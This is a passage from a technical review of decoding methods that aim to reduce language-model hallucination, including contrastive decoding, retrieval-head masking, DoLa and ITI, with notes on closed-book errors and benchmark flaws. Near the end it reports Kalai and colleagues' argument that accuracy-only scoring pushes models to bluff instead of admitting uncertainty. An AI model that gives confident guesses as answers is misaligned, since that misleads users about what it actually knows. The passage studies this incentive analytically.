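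On SQuAD v1.1, however, the constraint cannot explain all of Delta's gain, because Delta gained 3.0 points under greedy decoding, where the constraint alone has no effect. Sampling lowered the plain model's score by 1.3 points, and Delta's gain was 1.4 points larger with sampling than with greedy decoding. A natural guess is that the contrast accounts for about 3 points and that the extra gain comes from recovering what the plain model loses to sampling.

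The paper doesn't specify whether the model sampled its answers on CommonsenseQA and MMLU. By the same reasoning, if it had, the constraint should have raised Delta's accuracy. The lack of any gain suggests that the answers came from greedy decoding or from a direct comparison of the options' probabilities.

### Tests of the constraint in vision-language models

No one appears to have run Delta's constraint alone, but several groups have done this for the methods most similar to Delta. Delta is adapted from *visual contrastive decoding* (VCD), a method for models that answer questions about images. VCD adds noise to the image for its weakened run and then uses the same formula and constraint as Delta. Two related methods differ from VCD only in how they weaken the model. *Instruction contrastive decoding* (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and *self-introspective decoding* (SID) keeps only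 the parts of the image that the model attends to least.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined these methods on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture. Half the right answers are "Yes". In one of their examples, the right answer is "No", and the model gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Plain sampling would get this question wrong about one time in eleven. But the constraint discards "Yes" because 8.8% is just under a tenth of 91.2%, so the model always answers this question correctly.

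They then ran sampling with the constraint but without contrast on three models and three versions of the test, using images from the GQA dataset. The constraint alone raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points in all nine combinations. Their text puts the gain at about 2.5%, which is more than their own figures show. The average gains were 1.4 points for the constraint alone, 2.0 for VCD, 1.2 for SID and 0.9 for ICD. So the constraint alone did better than the full SID and ICD methods and achieved about two thirds of VCD's gain.

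Yin and colleagues attribute the methods' other gains on POPE to a bias towards "Yes". A model given a noisy image often fails to find the object and answers "No", so subtracting that run pushes every answer towards "Yes". With greedy decoding on photographs from the COCO dataset, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model answered "Yes" to only 39.2% of questions, and VCD raised its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. A crude rule that answered "Yes" in close cases reached 89.6% on the same questions. On a harder set of GQA questions, the model already answered "Yes" 54.0% of the time, and VCD lowered its accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. Delta's result on SQuAD v2 could be similar, because a model that declines too rarely will benefit from any push towards declining.

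### Later tests, and a qualification

Yes-or-no questions leave a method little room to make a difference, so the same may not hold for longer answers. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* by having three models describe 500 COCO photographs. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention an object not in the picture, so lower is better. The constraint's threshold was 0.1, as in Delta.

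| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD with constraint | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID with constraint | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. On the two newer ones, Qwen and InternVL, the constraint alone achieved more than 90% of greedy decoding's improvement, and adding a contrast removed most of that gain. On LLaVA, the constraint alone achieved a little over half of the improvement, and SID did slightly better.

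At the usual threshold of one tenth, the constraint still left sampled answers worded quite differently from greedy ones. Bendre and colleagues measured how much vocabulary two answers shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. For LLaVA, the overlap between sampled and greedy answers was 0.34 without the constraint and 0.41 with a threshold of one tenth. It reached 0.97 only at a threshold of 1, where only the top token and exact ties should survive. Yin and colleagues' claim that the constraint "reduces sampling to greedy search" is therefore too strong for long answers at the usual threshold, even though that threshold already gives most of the gain in accuracy.

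They also replaced VCD's contrast with random numbers of the same average size and spread, keeping the constraint. LLaVA's rate of faulty descriptions fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. If the contrast had carried useful information about which objects were in the picture, the random numbers should have done worse.

In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the constraint and found that some contrasts improved accuracy without it. In their main test, the model sees one of 2,000 images and picks the object it contains from five lettered options, a format closer to CommonsenseQA's than POPE's is. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model scored 71.1% with no contrast. VCD lowered this to 69.2%, but ICD raised it to 77.5% and SID to 81.5%. A fourth method, AvisC, reached 83.1%. Its weakened run keeps only the parts of the image that draw unusually high attention. Tripling the strength of the contrast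 raised AvisC's score to 87.2% and lowered VCD's to 63.3%.

These gains may overstate how often a contrast moves a better option into first place. Chen and colleagues sampled the answers, so a contrast that only widened the lead of the top option would also have raised accuracy. Even so, the large differences between methods suggest that much depends on how the weakened run damages the input. VCD, which adds random noise, lowered accuracy on this task for all four models they tested. Delta's random mask is the textual counterpart of that noise, which is one reason, though only by analogy, to expect little from it on multiple-choice questions.

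### How far the results carry over to Delta

The constraint acts on token probabilities whether the input is an image or text, so the mechanism should carry over to text, though the size of the effect may differ. Sampling lowered LLaVA's score by about 3.5 points on POPE's COCO questions and Llama's by nearly 13 points on TriviaQA, so the constraint had much more to recover on TriviaQA. Delta's contrast is also weaker, with *a* = 0.3 where the vision experiments mostly used 1, so the constraint should account for a larger share of Delta's effect.

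Some direct evidence from text comes from tests of the same rule on its own, as a popular sampling method called *min-p*. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested it with a threshold of 0.05 on several models, including Llama 3.1 8B at four levels of compression. One test was MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU with ten options, on which the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. At a temperature of 1, as in the Delta experiment, min-p raised Llama's accuracy by about 11 points without any contrast. Six other models kept their accuracy at that temperature, and no rule of this kind gave them a clear gain.

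The 11 points come from 50 questions, all on business, and La Rosa attributes the losses at high temperatures mainly to long answers that degenerate into nonsense or never reach a conclusion. A short TriviaQA answer has fewer chances to fail this way. The 11 points are therefore not an estimate of the constraint's effect in Delta. They do show that Delta's model is unusually sensitive to sampling at a temperature of 1, which makes plain sampling a weak baseline for it.

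Min-p does not usually score much higher than greedy decoding either. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) reports min-p's best scores alongside greedy ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.06% with min-p and 84.91% with greedy decoding. The gap was larger on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (32.2% against 29.0%), but picking the best of several settings favours min-p. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) found that min-p had no consistent advantage over other sampling methods on GSM8K when each got the same amount of tuning.

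The sampled gains on TriviaQA and Natural Questions are weak evidence that Delta's contrast between masked and unmasked prompts reduces hallucination, because the constraint could have produced much of them. This problem doesn't affect the greedy gains on SQuAD or the lack of benefit on CommonsenseQA and MMLU. On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, the constraint could only have helped Delta, but Delta still scored slightly below the baseline.

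## Attention heads that copy context and layers that store facts

CAD's formula has a separate term for the context, so the adjustment cancels out on a closed-book question. A method that acts inside the network has no such term, so whether it can help without a passage depends on which parts of the network it changes and what those parts do when the prompt contains only a question.

### What the two kinds of component do

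The models in these experiments are mostly *transformers*. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 *attention heads* each. An attention head gives every earlier token a weight and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current token's vector. A *feed-forward* block then processes each token's vector on its own. If *x* is the vector that enters a layer, then

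$$x' = x + \sum_{h} \mathrm{head}_h(x, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{FFN}(x')$$

After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into logits.

A date in a passage can reach the answer only through attention heads, because nothing else moves information between tokens. A feed-forward block processes one token's vector at a time, so any fact it adds that was not already in that vector must come from its weights. This underlies the common view that attention handles context and feed-forward blocks store knowledge.

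In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025) found signs of this division in Llama 2 7B. They compared faithful and hallucinated answers based on retrieved documents. For each head, they measured how closely the generated tokens resembled the context tokens the head attended to most. This score was higher in the faithful answers for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. They also measured how much each feed-forward block changed the model's provisional prediction of the next token. In the later layers, these changes were larger in the hallucinated answers. The results fit the idea that stored knowledge can override a document. However, the second measure counts any change made by a feed-forward block as stored knowledge, so part of this interpretation is an assumption.

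The division between copying context and storing facts is also far from strict. To complete "The capital of France is", a model has to carry information from the "France" token to the last token, which only attention can do. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) describes heads that attend to the subject of a sentence and extract its attributes in this way. Some heads also store facts themselves. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) examined cases where a model extracts an attribute of a subject. In 30.2% of these cases for GPT-2 and 39.3% for GPT-J, it found a head whose own weights link the subject to the attribute. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reports heads whose weights encode whole relations, such as country to capital. A method that aims to weaken only the use of context therefore has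 to select heads carefully.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, devised a way to pick them. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question that only the needle could answer. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the ideal way to enjoy sunny weather in San Francisco. A head gets credit for a token if the model outputs that token while the head's strongest attention is on the same token in the needle. The head's score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies in this way:

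$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{\text{needle tokens copied by } h}{\text{tokens in the needle}}$$

Wu and colleagues scored each attention head by the fraction of the needle's tokens it copied, so a head that copied nine of ten tokens scored 0.9. They averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and called any head that averaged at least 0.1 a *retrieval head*. Only about 3 to 6% of heads qualified, and roughly half to three quarters never copied anything.

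They then masked these heads, removing their contribution while leaving the rest of the network intact. With the top 50 masked, every model they tested scored below 50 on the needle test, while masking random heads lowered scores much less.

The most relevant experiment used Mistral 7B Instruct on MMLU, on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, and on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts to be combined. When the model gave only its answer, masking retrieval heads made little difference, and neither did masking random heads. When it reasoned step by step first, masking retrieval heads clearly hurt. The model overlooked information in the question and reasoned from invented details. Wu and colleagues suggest that a direct answer comes mainly from knowledge in the feed-forward blocks, whereas a chain of reasoning has to refer back to the question and to its own earlier steps. (Reasoning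 can also help a model recall stored facts, as *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found, but that is a separate effect.)

Later work supports the result for step-by-step answers. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) masked 25 heads at a time on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test built for multi-step reasoning. On the English questions, masking retrieval heads cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.6% to 17.0%, while masking random heads cut it only to 41.7%. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell less when its retrieval heads were masked, from 42.6% to 33.2%. Models seem to differ in how much they rely on a few heads. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) found that copying is concentrated in a small set of heads in Llama 3.1 8B but more spread out in Qwen3 8B, where the remaining heads can partly make up for the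 masked ones.

Masking retrieval heads can also lower the accuracy of direct answers that depend on something in the prompt. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, and masking lowered their accuracy by 38.8 points on average with step-by-step reasoning and by 24.3 points without it.

### Finding the right letter

The claim that answer-only MMLU barely needs such heads has held up less well. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) point out in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* that MMLU requires a model both to know the right answer and to look up the letter next to it.

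They traced this lookup to pairs of heads. One head gathers the content of each option into the line break at its end. A head in a later layer attends from "Answer:" to the line break of the right option and brings back what the model needs to produce its letter. To find more heads of this kind, they gave models lists of arbitrary pairs, such as "scallops:84", and checked which heads mattered most for looking up a number. They then disabled these heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model Huang and Chen used for Delta:

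| Heads disabled | MMLU | Six other knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| 10 | 61.9% | 67.1% |
| 20 | 38.1% | 64.8% |
| 30 | 38.7% | 64.4% |

The other tests, on science and common sense, are scored by the probability the model gives each answer's full text, so the model does not have to find a letter. The format affects how much accuracy falls when heads are disabled, even if the questions are the same. With 20 heads disabled, accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions fell from 54.9% to 47.3% with answer-text scoring, but from 84.3% to 49.3% in a chat version.

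Bick and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that MMLU measures retrieval more than knowledge. Their main evidence is a Llama model cut down to its first 18 layers, with a single attention head in each of the last two of those layers. It scored 66% on MMLU but only 39% on the other tests, and removing either of those two heads reduced its MMLU score to chance. But copying a letter cannot by itself produce 66%, because the model also has to determine which letter is right. The cut-down model may still hold the relevant facts but lack the later layers it needs to predict the wording of a full answer.

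Bick and colleagues' result does not directly contradict Wu and colleagues' result. Bick and colleagues disabled heads that look things up in a list, while Wu and colleagues used a different model and masked heads that copy words out of long texts. Models may have several partly separate sets of heads that use the prompt. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) identified "contextual heads", which control how much attention a model pays to relevant text. In Llama 3.2 3B, only five of the top 20 contextual heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads.

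Copying heads can therefore be essential on a closed-book prompt, but amplifying them would not necessarily raise the score. Suppose a contrastive method subtracts the scores from a damaged run that can no longer find the letter. If that run rates A, B, C and D about equally, their order stays the same. If it favours one letter, the subtraction penalises that letter, whether or not it is right.

### DeCoRe with and without a passage

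*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a contrastive method based on retrieval heads. The method runs the model on the full prompt twice, once normally and once with the top retrieval heads masked, and combines the two outputs with the same formula as CAD and Delta. Because both runs use the full prompt, DeCoRe can run on any prompt, with or without a passage.

One version keeps *a*, the strength of the contrast, fixed. The other sets it at each step to the *entropy* of the normal run's probabilities, which is higher when the model is less certain (*z* is again everything the model has received and written so far):

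$$a = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid z)\log P(y \mid z)$$

This makes the method's adjustments larger when the model is unsure, but they still mostly change the top token only in near-ties. Suppose only two tokens have non-negligible probability, and the normal run splits it 60 to 40. The entropy is then 0.67 (with natural logarithms), and the second token overtakes the first if the masked run favours the first by more than about 73 to 27. With a 90 to 10 split, the masked run would have to favour the first token by nearly 8,000 to one.

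The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. An answer counts as correct if it contains one of the accepted answers. The MuSiQue rows are for direct answers.

| Test | Setting | Plain | DeCoRe, fixed *a* | DeCoRe, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | open-book | 60.62 | 64.43 | 66.08 |
| NQ-Open | open-book | 69.68 | 70.62 | 70.66 |
| MuSiQue | open-book | 58.83 | 61.23 | 61.98 |
| TriviaQA | closed-book | 56.58 | 56.93 | 56.40 |
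| PopQA | closed-book | 26.64 | 26.86 | 26.88 |
| NQ-Open | closed-book | 29.04 | 29.42 | 28.96 |
| MuSiQue | closed-book | 7.41 | 7.90 | 7.70 |

PopQA asks about obscure people and things. The largest closed-book gain is half a point, while the entropy version gained 5.5 points on NQ-Swap, where the passage contradicts what the model may have learned. (CAD did better still on NQ-Swap, with 74.21.)

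The rows for NQ-Open and MuSiQue are the most useful because they compare the same tests with and without passages. On NQ-Open, where the percentages fit 2,655 questions in both settings, the entropy version gained 26 right answers with a passage and lost 2 without one. On MuSiQue, where the percentages fit 2,417 questions, it gained 76 right answers with passages and 7 without. When the model reasoned step by step, it gained 112 with passages and lost 17 without. The lack of benefit on closed-book tests therefore isn't due to the questions themselves. However, the NQ-Open gain is small even with a passage, perhaps because most passages agree with what the model would say anyway.

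If anything, the comparison favors DeCoRe, because the table reports the entropy version's best result from ten mask sizes for each of NQ-Swap, NQ-Open, TriviaQA and PopQA. Gema and colleagues tried masking 10 to 100 heads in steps of 10, and masking only 10 always worked best on the closed-book tests. With 100 heads masked, the entropy version's TriviaQA score fell to 52.2, well below plain decoding, while its NQ-Swap score was 63.9, still above plain decoding.

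Tests of the masked model on its own help to explain this. Masking ten retrieval heads cut the NQ-Swap score from 60.6 to 42.9, but masking ten random heads left it at 61.4. On TriviaQA, masking ten retrieval heads lowered the score by 0.8 points, and masking ten random heads lowered it by 0.4. With 100 heads masked, the TriviaQA score was lower for random heads (47.0) than for retrieval heads (52.6), though the random result varied a lot between draws. Retrieval heads therefore appear to matter about as much as any others for recalling facts. Masking them gives DeCoRe a copy of the model that is somewhat worse in general but not especially likely to get wrong the facts that the full model knows.

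Gema and colleagues suggest that DeCoRe has less effect on recall when masking creates little difference between the two runs. This fits the results with ten heads masked but not the loss of more than four points with 100 masked, when the contrast must have changed many answers, more of them for the worse. They accept that the gains in recall are "marginal" and that retrieval heads may play no primary role in recall beyond moving information.

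### The exception of TruthfulQA

DeCoRe did improve several scores on TruthfulQA, which also supplies no passage. Its 817 questions are designed to elicit popular falsehoods, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In MC1, a multiple-choice version, the model has to give the one true option a higher probability than any false one.

With Llama 3 70B, the entropy version raised MC1 accuracy from 49.6% to 54.0%, or 36 more correct answers. All ten mask sizes beat plain decoding, so the gain didn't depend on a lucky choice of mask. With the 8B model, all ten did worse than plain decoding, and the best scored 38.4% against 39.4%. The masked 8B model on its own did better than the full one, reaching 41.5% with 40 heads masked. DeCoRe relies on the masked copy making more errors than the full model. On this test the 8B copy often made fewer, so subtracting its predictions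 could be expected to lower accuracy.

In the written version, a model writes its own answer or declines with "I have no comment". Two grading models then judge whether the answer is true and whether it is informative. DeCoRe's entropy version raised the 8B model's share of answers that were both from 44.6% to 53.0%. Little of this gain came from better facts, since the share of true answers among the questions it answered hardly changed (from 65.5% to 65.9%). The model also declined less often, on 38.7% of questions instead of 43.9%. The published percentages imply that the graders rated about a quarter of the plain model's refusals as informative, and about 40% of DeCoRe's, which would account for roughly half of the gain. With the 70B model, the combined score fell from 66.5% to 49.1%, again mostly because of how the graders rated refusals.

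TruthfulQA measures something different from TriviaQA or PopQA. A model that has stored the relevant facts can still score badly on TruthfulQA if it has also learned a popular falsehood and assigns the falsehood a higher probability. A contrastive method can in principle correct this without adding knowledge, much as Holtzman and colleagues' correction did for the wording of options on CommonsenseQA. Scores on the written version also depend on how readily the model declines to answer and how graders score refusals. Gains on TruthfulQA show that a contrastive method can improve closed-book answers, but they are weak evidence that it would help on MMLU, where most questions have no popular falsehood among the options.

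### Methods that do not depend on context

If context-dependent methods fail to help on closed-book tests only because those tests supply no passage, methods that target stored knowledge should do better there. Gema and colleagues ran two such methods on the same tests.

*DoLa*, short for decoding by contrasting layers, compares a model's last layer with an earlier one. The network can convert the vector at any layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. DoLa picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones, and favours tokens whose probability has risen most since that layer. The idea is that facts enter the prediction mainly in later layers, so a late rise suggests factual knowledge.

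*Inference-time intervention* (ITI) uses simple classifiers, trained on TruthfulQA answers, to find attention heads whose activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) differ between true and false statements. During decoding, it shifts those activations in the "true" direction.

The table gives closed-book results for Llama 3 8B. DoLa has two rows because Gema and colleagues tested it with the earlier layer taken from the lower half of the network and from the upper half.

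| Method | TruthfulQA (MC1) | TriviaQA | PopQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 39.41 | 56.58 | 26.64 | 29.04 |
| DoLa, lower half | 39.05 | 56.63 | 26.58 | 29.15 |
| DoLa, upper half | 38.68 | 56.50 | 26.49 | 29.19 |
| ITI | 43.70 | 48.41 | 15.63 | 22.07 |

DoLa barely changed any recall score. ITI did well on TruthfulQA, the source of its training data, but lost 8 points on TriviaQA and 11 on PopQA. With the 70B model, ITI lost about a point on TriviaQA and also did slightly worse than plain decoding on TruthfulQA.

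Ordinary contrastive decoding, which subtracts a smaller model's predictions, shows the same trade-off. Subtracting the 8B model's predictions from the 70B model's raised TruthfulQA MC1 accuracy from 49.6% to 57.8% but lowered the TriviaQA score from 74.8 to 72.8. The smaller model presumably repeats many of the same popular falsehoods, so the subtraction helps on TruthfulQA. But it also gets many TriviaQA answers right, and the subtraction penalises those too.

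No method in the comparison raised TriviaQA, PopQA or closed-book NQ-Open by as much as 0.4 points at either model size, so the null result is not specific to methods that strengthen the use of context. None of these methods changes the model's weights, and none reliably recovered facts that plain decoding missed. A closed-book null result alone is therefore poor evidence that a method depends on context. A larger gain with a passage than without one is better evidence, and DeCoRe shows this difference. DoLa does not, since it gained less than 0.4 points with the 8B model even on NQ-Swap, where the passage mattered most.

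### Re-tests of DoLa and ITI

DoLa's original results were much better, but they came only from the first generation of Llama models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) re-tested it on ten models, trying several ranges of layers and plausibility thresholds and reporting the best combination for each model. On TruthfulQA, MC1 accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for the original 7-billion-parameter Llama and from 23% to 26% for Pythia, another older model. It stayed the same for five models and fell for three, including from 44% to 39% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2. On FACTOR, which asks a model to pick the true continuation of a news text, only the original Llama gained more than a point.

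They also found a scoring error in the original work. DoLa's contrast produces a log ratio for each token, and its developers had added these ratios up as if they were log probabilities. Unlike a log probability, a log ratio can be above zero, so some answers scored higher because they were longer. On MC2, which measures how much of the probability goes to true options, Llama improved by 23 points (from 41% to 64%) under the original scoring. Correct scoring reduced the improvement to 11 points.

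Da Silva and colleagues then tracked the probabilities of true and false answers across layers. In the models they plotted, both stayed low through the early layers and rose sharply at the same layer. An early layer therefore provides little information about which answer is true, and subtracting it mostly raises or lowers both together. This undermines DoLa's assumption that factual knowledge emerges gradually and can be isolated by comparing layers.

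No one appears to have re-tested ITI on a similar scale, but related methods have proved unreliable. Da Silva and colleagues also tested two other techniques, which add or substitute activations, on up to 36 models and found that the results varied widely between model families and sizes. One possible reason, raised in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), is that a fixed shift in one direction may not match how a model represents the target behaviour. If so, a direction learned from TruthfulQA could easily fail to carry over to ordinary recall, as it did on TriviaQA and PopQA.

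## Closed-book errors and what multiple-choice accuracy can show

None of the methods in the DeCoRe comparison reliably recovered facts that plain decoding missed. How much any such method could recover depends on why the model was wrong, which multiple-choice accuracy does not show.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

A model can miss a closed-book question because its weights do not contain the fact, because they contain it but the model fails to produce it, or because the model reasons badly from facts it has. GPT-3's answer of 23 chromosomes is consistent with all three explanations. The model may never have learned the number for ordinary body cells, may have learned it but given the familiar "23 pairs" a higher score, or may have recalled the pairs and failed to double them.

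If the model lacks the necessary fact, a method that works at answer time can only lead it to decline to answer, unless someone puts the fact into the prompt.

Facts that the model stores but does not produce are a better target. Reasoning before answering can help even when a question needs one fact and no deduction. *Thinking to Recall* attributes this to the extra computation that the added tokens provide, regardless of their content, and to the related facts that the model writes down, which make the right one easier to retrieve. Favouring lines of reasoning whose stated facts were true improved accuracy further.

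Fixing reasoning errors takes more or better reasoning steps. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. The task is awkward for a language model because it receives the word as chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. Contrastive decoding rescales the scores for the next token but doesn't add the step of spelling out the word.

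### How HACK sorts errors

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tried to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has but doesn't express. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They treated a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none was. The table gives the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

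| Right answers out of six | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 66.0% | 30.8% |
| One to five | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| None | 30.6% | 64.4% |

They then repeated the known questions with different prompts, some requesting accuracy, some adopting a persona, and some resembling ordinary requests. The models now got 3 to 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to give truthful and meticulously accurate responses. The new prompts also contained one solved example instead of three, so the wording may not explain every change.

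To check this sorting, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' activations towards those typical of right answers, much as ITI does. For Llama on TriviaQA, this corrected 13 to 17% of the errors on known questions but only 5 to 7% on unknown ones. The difference supports the idea that the two groups of errors have different causes.

By these figures, most of Llama's closed-book errors come from missing knowledge. With the ordinary-sounding prompts, it gave wrong answers to 5.2% of the known TriviaQA questions, which is 3.4% of all the questions, while another 30.6% were unknown. Leaving aside the few questions between known and unknown, fixing every error on known questions would remove only about a tenth of all errors on TriviaQA and about a twentieth on Natural Questions.

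HACK also sorts errors by certainty, which it measures by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, or how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The cut-off between high and low certainty is the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, test and measure, 9 to 43% of errors on known questions had high certainty. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model in the Delta experiment, the share under the first-token measure was 27% on TriviaQA and 30% on Natural Questions.

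Delta can correct few confident errors of this kind, since it mostly changes answers when the top options are nearly tied. Simhi and colleagues found that methods that make a model decline to answer when it is unsure did well on hallucinations in general but much worse on these errors.

### Knowledge that never reaches the output

HACK's "unknown" group is probably too large, because a model can store a fact and still fail to state it in six attempts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this *hidden knowledge*. They measure how well a model knows the answer to a question by pairing every right answer with every plausible wrong one:

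$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability it assigns to the answer, or from a *probe*, a simple classifier that scores answers using the model's internal activations. The model has hidden knowledge if *K* is higher with the probe's score than with any score based on the output.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B, so a method that surfaces hidden knowledge would have less of it to surface in Llama.

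One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The probe still ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second. A contrastive method with Delta's plausibility constraint would very probably have discarded "Volvo" before the subtraction could raise its ranking, because its probability is far below a tenth of BMW's.

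On about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated the right answer. HACK would class these facts as unknown. The probe learned from labelled answers to other questions, so part of its success could come from general cues about what right answers look like, but such cues would not easily explain a perfect ranking against the model's own wrong answers.

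Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, averaged over the three models. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the candidates wherever the model had failed to generate it raised accuracy to 32.0%. A multiple-choice test similarly includes the right answer among the options, which removes some recall failures that a decoding method might otherwise have fixed.

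Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) observed this directly in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played but not which band played its first show at the Boardwalk. Without answer options, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. With options, reversed questions were no harder than questions in the original order for any of the 13 models.

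In larger models, a smaller share of errors also comes from missing facts and a larger share from failure to recall stored ones. Google's Gemma 3 had not stored 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters, but only 23% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98%, yet without reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that such models could not recall directly, but at most a fifth of the facts they had not stored.

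The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model can complete it in either of two tasks that supply the preceding Wikipedia text, but it counts as recalled only if the model correctly answers all four questions about it. Even so, missing knowledge is clearly a larger part of the problem for small models, so answer-time methods may help more on frontier models than on the 8-billion-parameter model that Huang and Chen used.

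### Why accuracy cannot reward "I don't know"

A model that lacks a fact can still avoid a false statement by declining to answer. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model has learned the answers to 60 and picks at random on the other 40. On average, it will get 60 + 40 × ¼ = 70 right and 30 wrong. If it declined to answer those 40, it would make no errors, but its accuracy would fall to 60%.

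The model cannot decline to answer questions on MMLU, so its score could not reflect a greater tendency to decline, which Delta may have produced on SQuAD v2.

Kalai and colleagues show that if a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing is never worse than declining to answer. A guess with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while declining always scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, including MMLU-Pro, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who optimise for such tests end up with models that bluff. The arithmetic is certain, but the claim that it explains why hallucinations persist is an argument about incentives, not an experimental result.

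Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers, and to penalise errors accordingly. For a threshold *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of one half, each error subtracts one point, so the guessing model would score 70 − 30 = 40 and the model that declines would score 60. With a threshold of one quarter, each error subtracts a third of a point, and both models would score 60, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

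Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. If a method cut GPT-3's confidence in its wrong answer of 23 chromosomes from 97.5% to 40%, a user who saw the probabilities would have good reason to check it. The benchmark would still record the same error if that answer remained the most probable option.

### Room for improvement and faulty questions

A method cannot raise a model's score much if it is already close to the maximum. The strongest models are near that point on MMLU, where Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* puts frontier models at or above the human baseline. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the top 15 models in early 2026 all scored at least 87%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 91.2%.

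Near the top, MMLU can miss large improvements in what a model recalls. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compares two of the company's base models, meaning models before their final training as assistants:

| Test | V3.2 | V4-Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.8 | 90.1 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA | 83.3 | 85.6 | 2.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 28.3 | 55.2 | 26.9 |
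| FACTS Parametric | 27.1 | 62.6 | 35.5 |

The last two tests have factual questions with no answer options. But the multiple-choice format cannot be the only reason for MMLU's small gain, since TriviaQA also has no options and its score rose by the same amount. Both older tests were already easy for V3.2.

Some of the remaining errors on MMLU are due to faults in the test itself. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. They found unclear questions, garbled options, questions with no right answer or several, and wrong answer keys. More than 9% of the sample was faulty, or an estimated 6.49% of the full test after allowing for the different sizes of the subjects. Virology was the worst, with faults in 57% of its questions. Removing the faulty questions raised the largest Llama 3.1 model's virology score from 57%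 to 93% and its rank from 16th to first.

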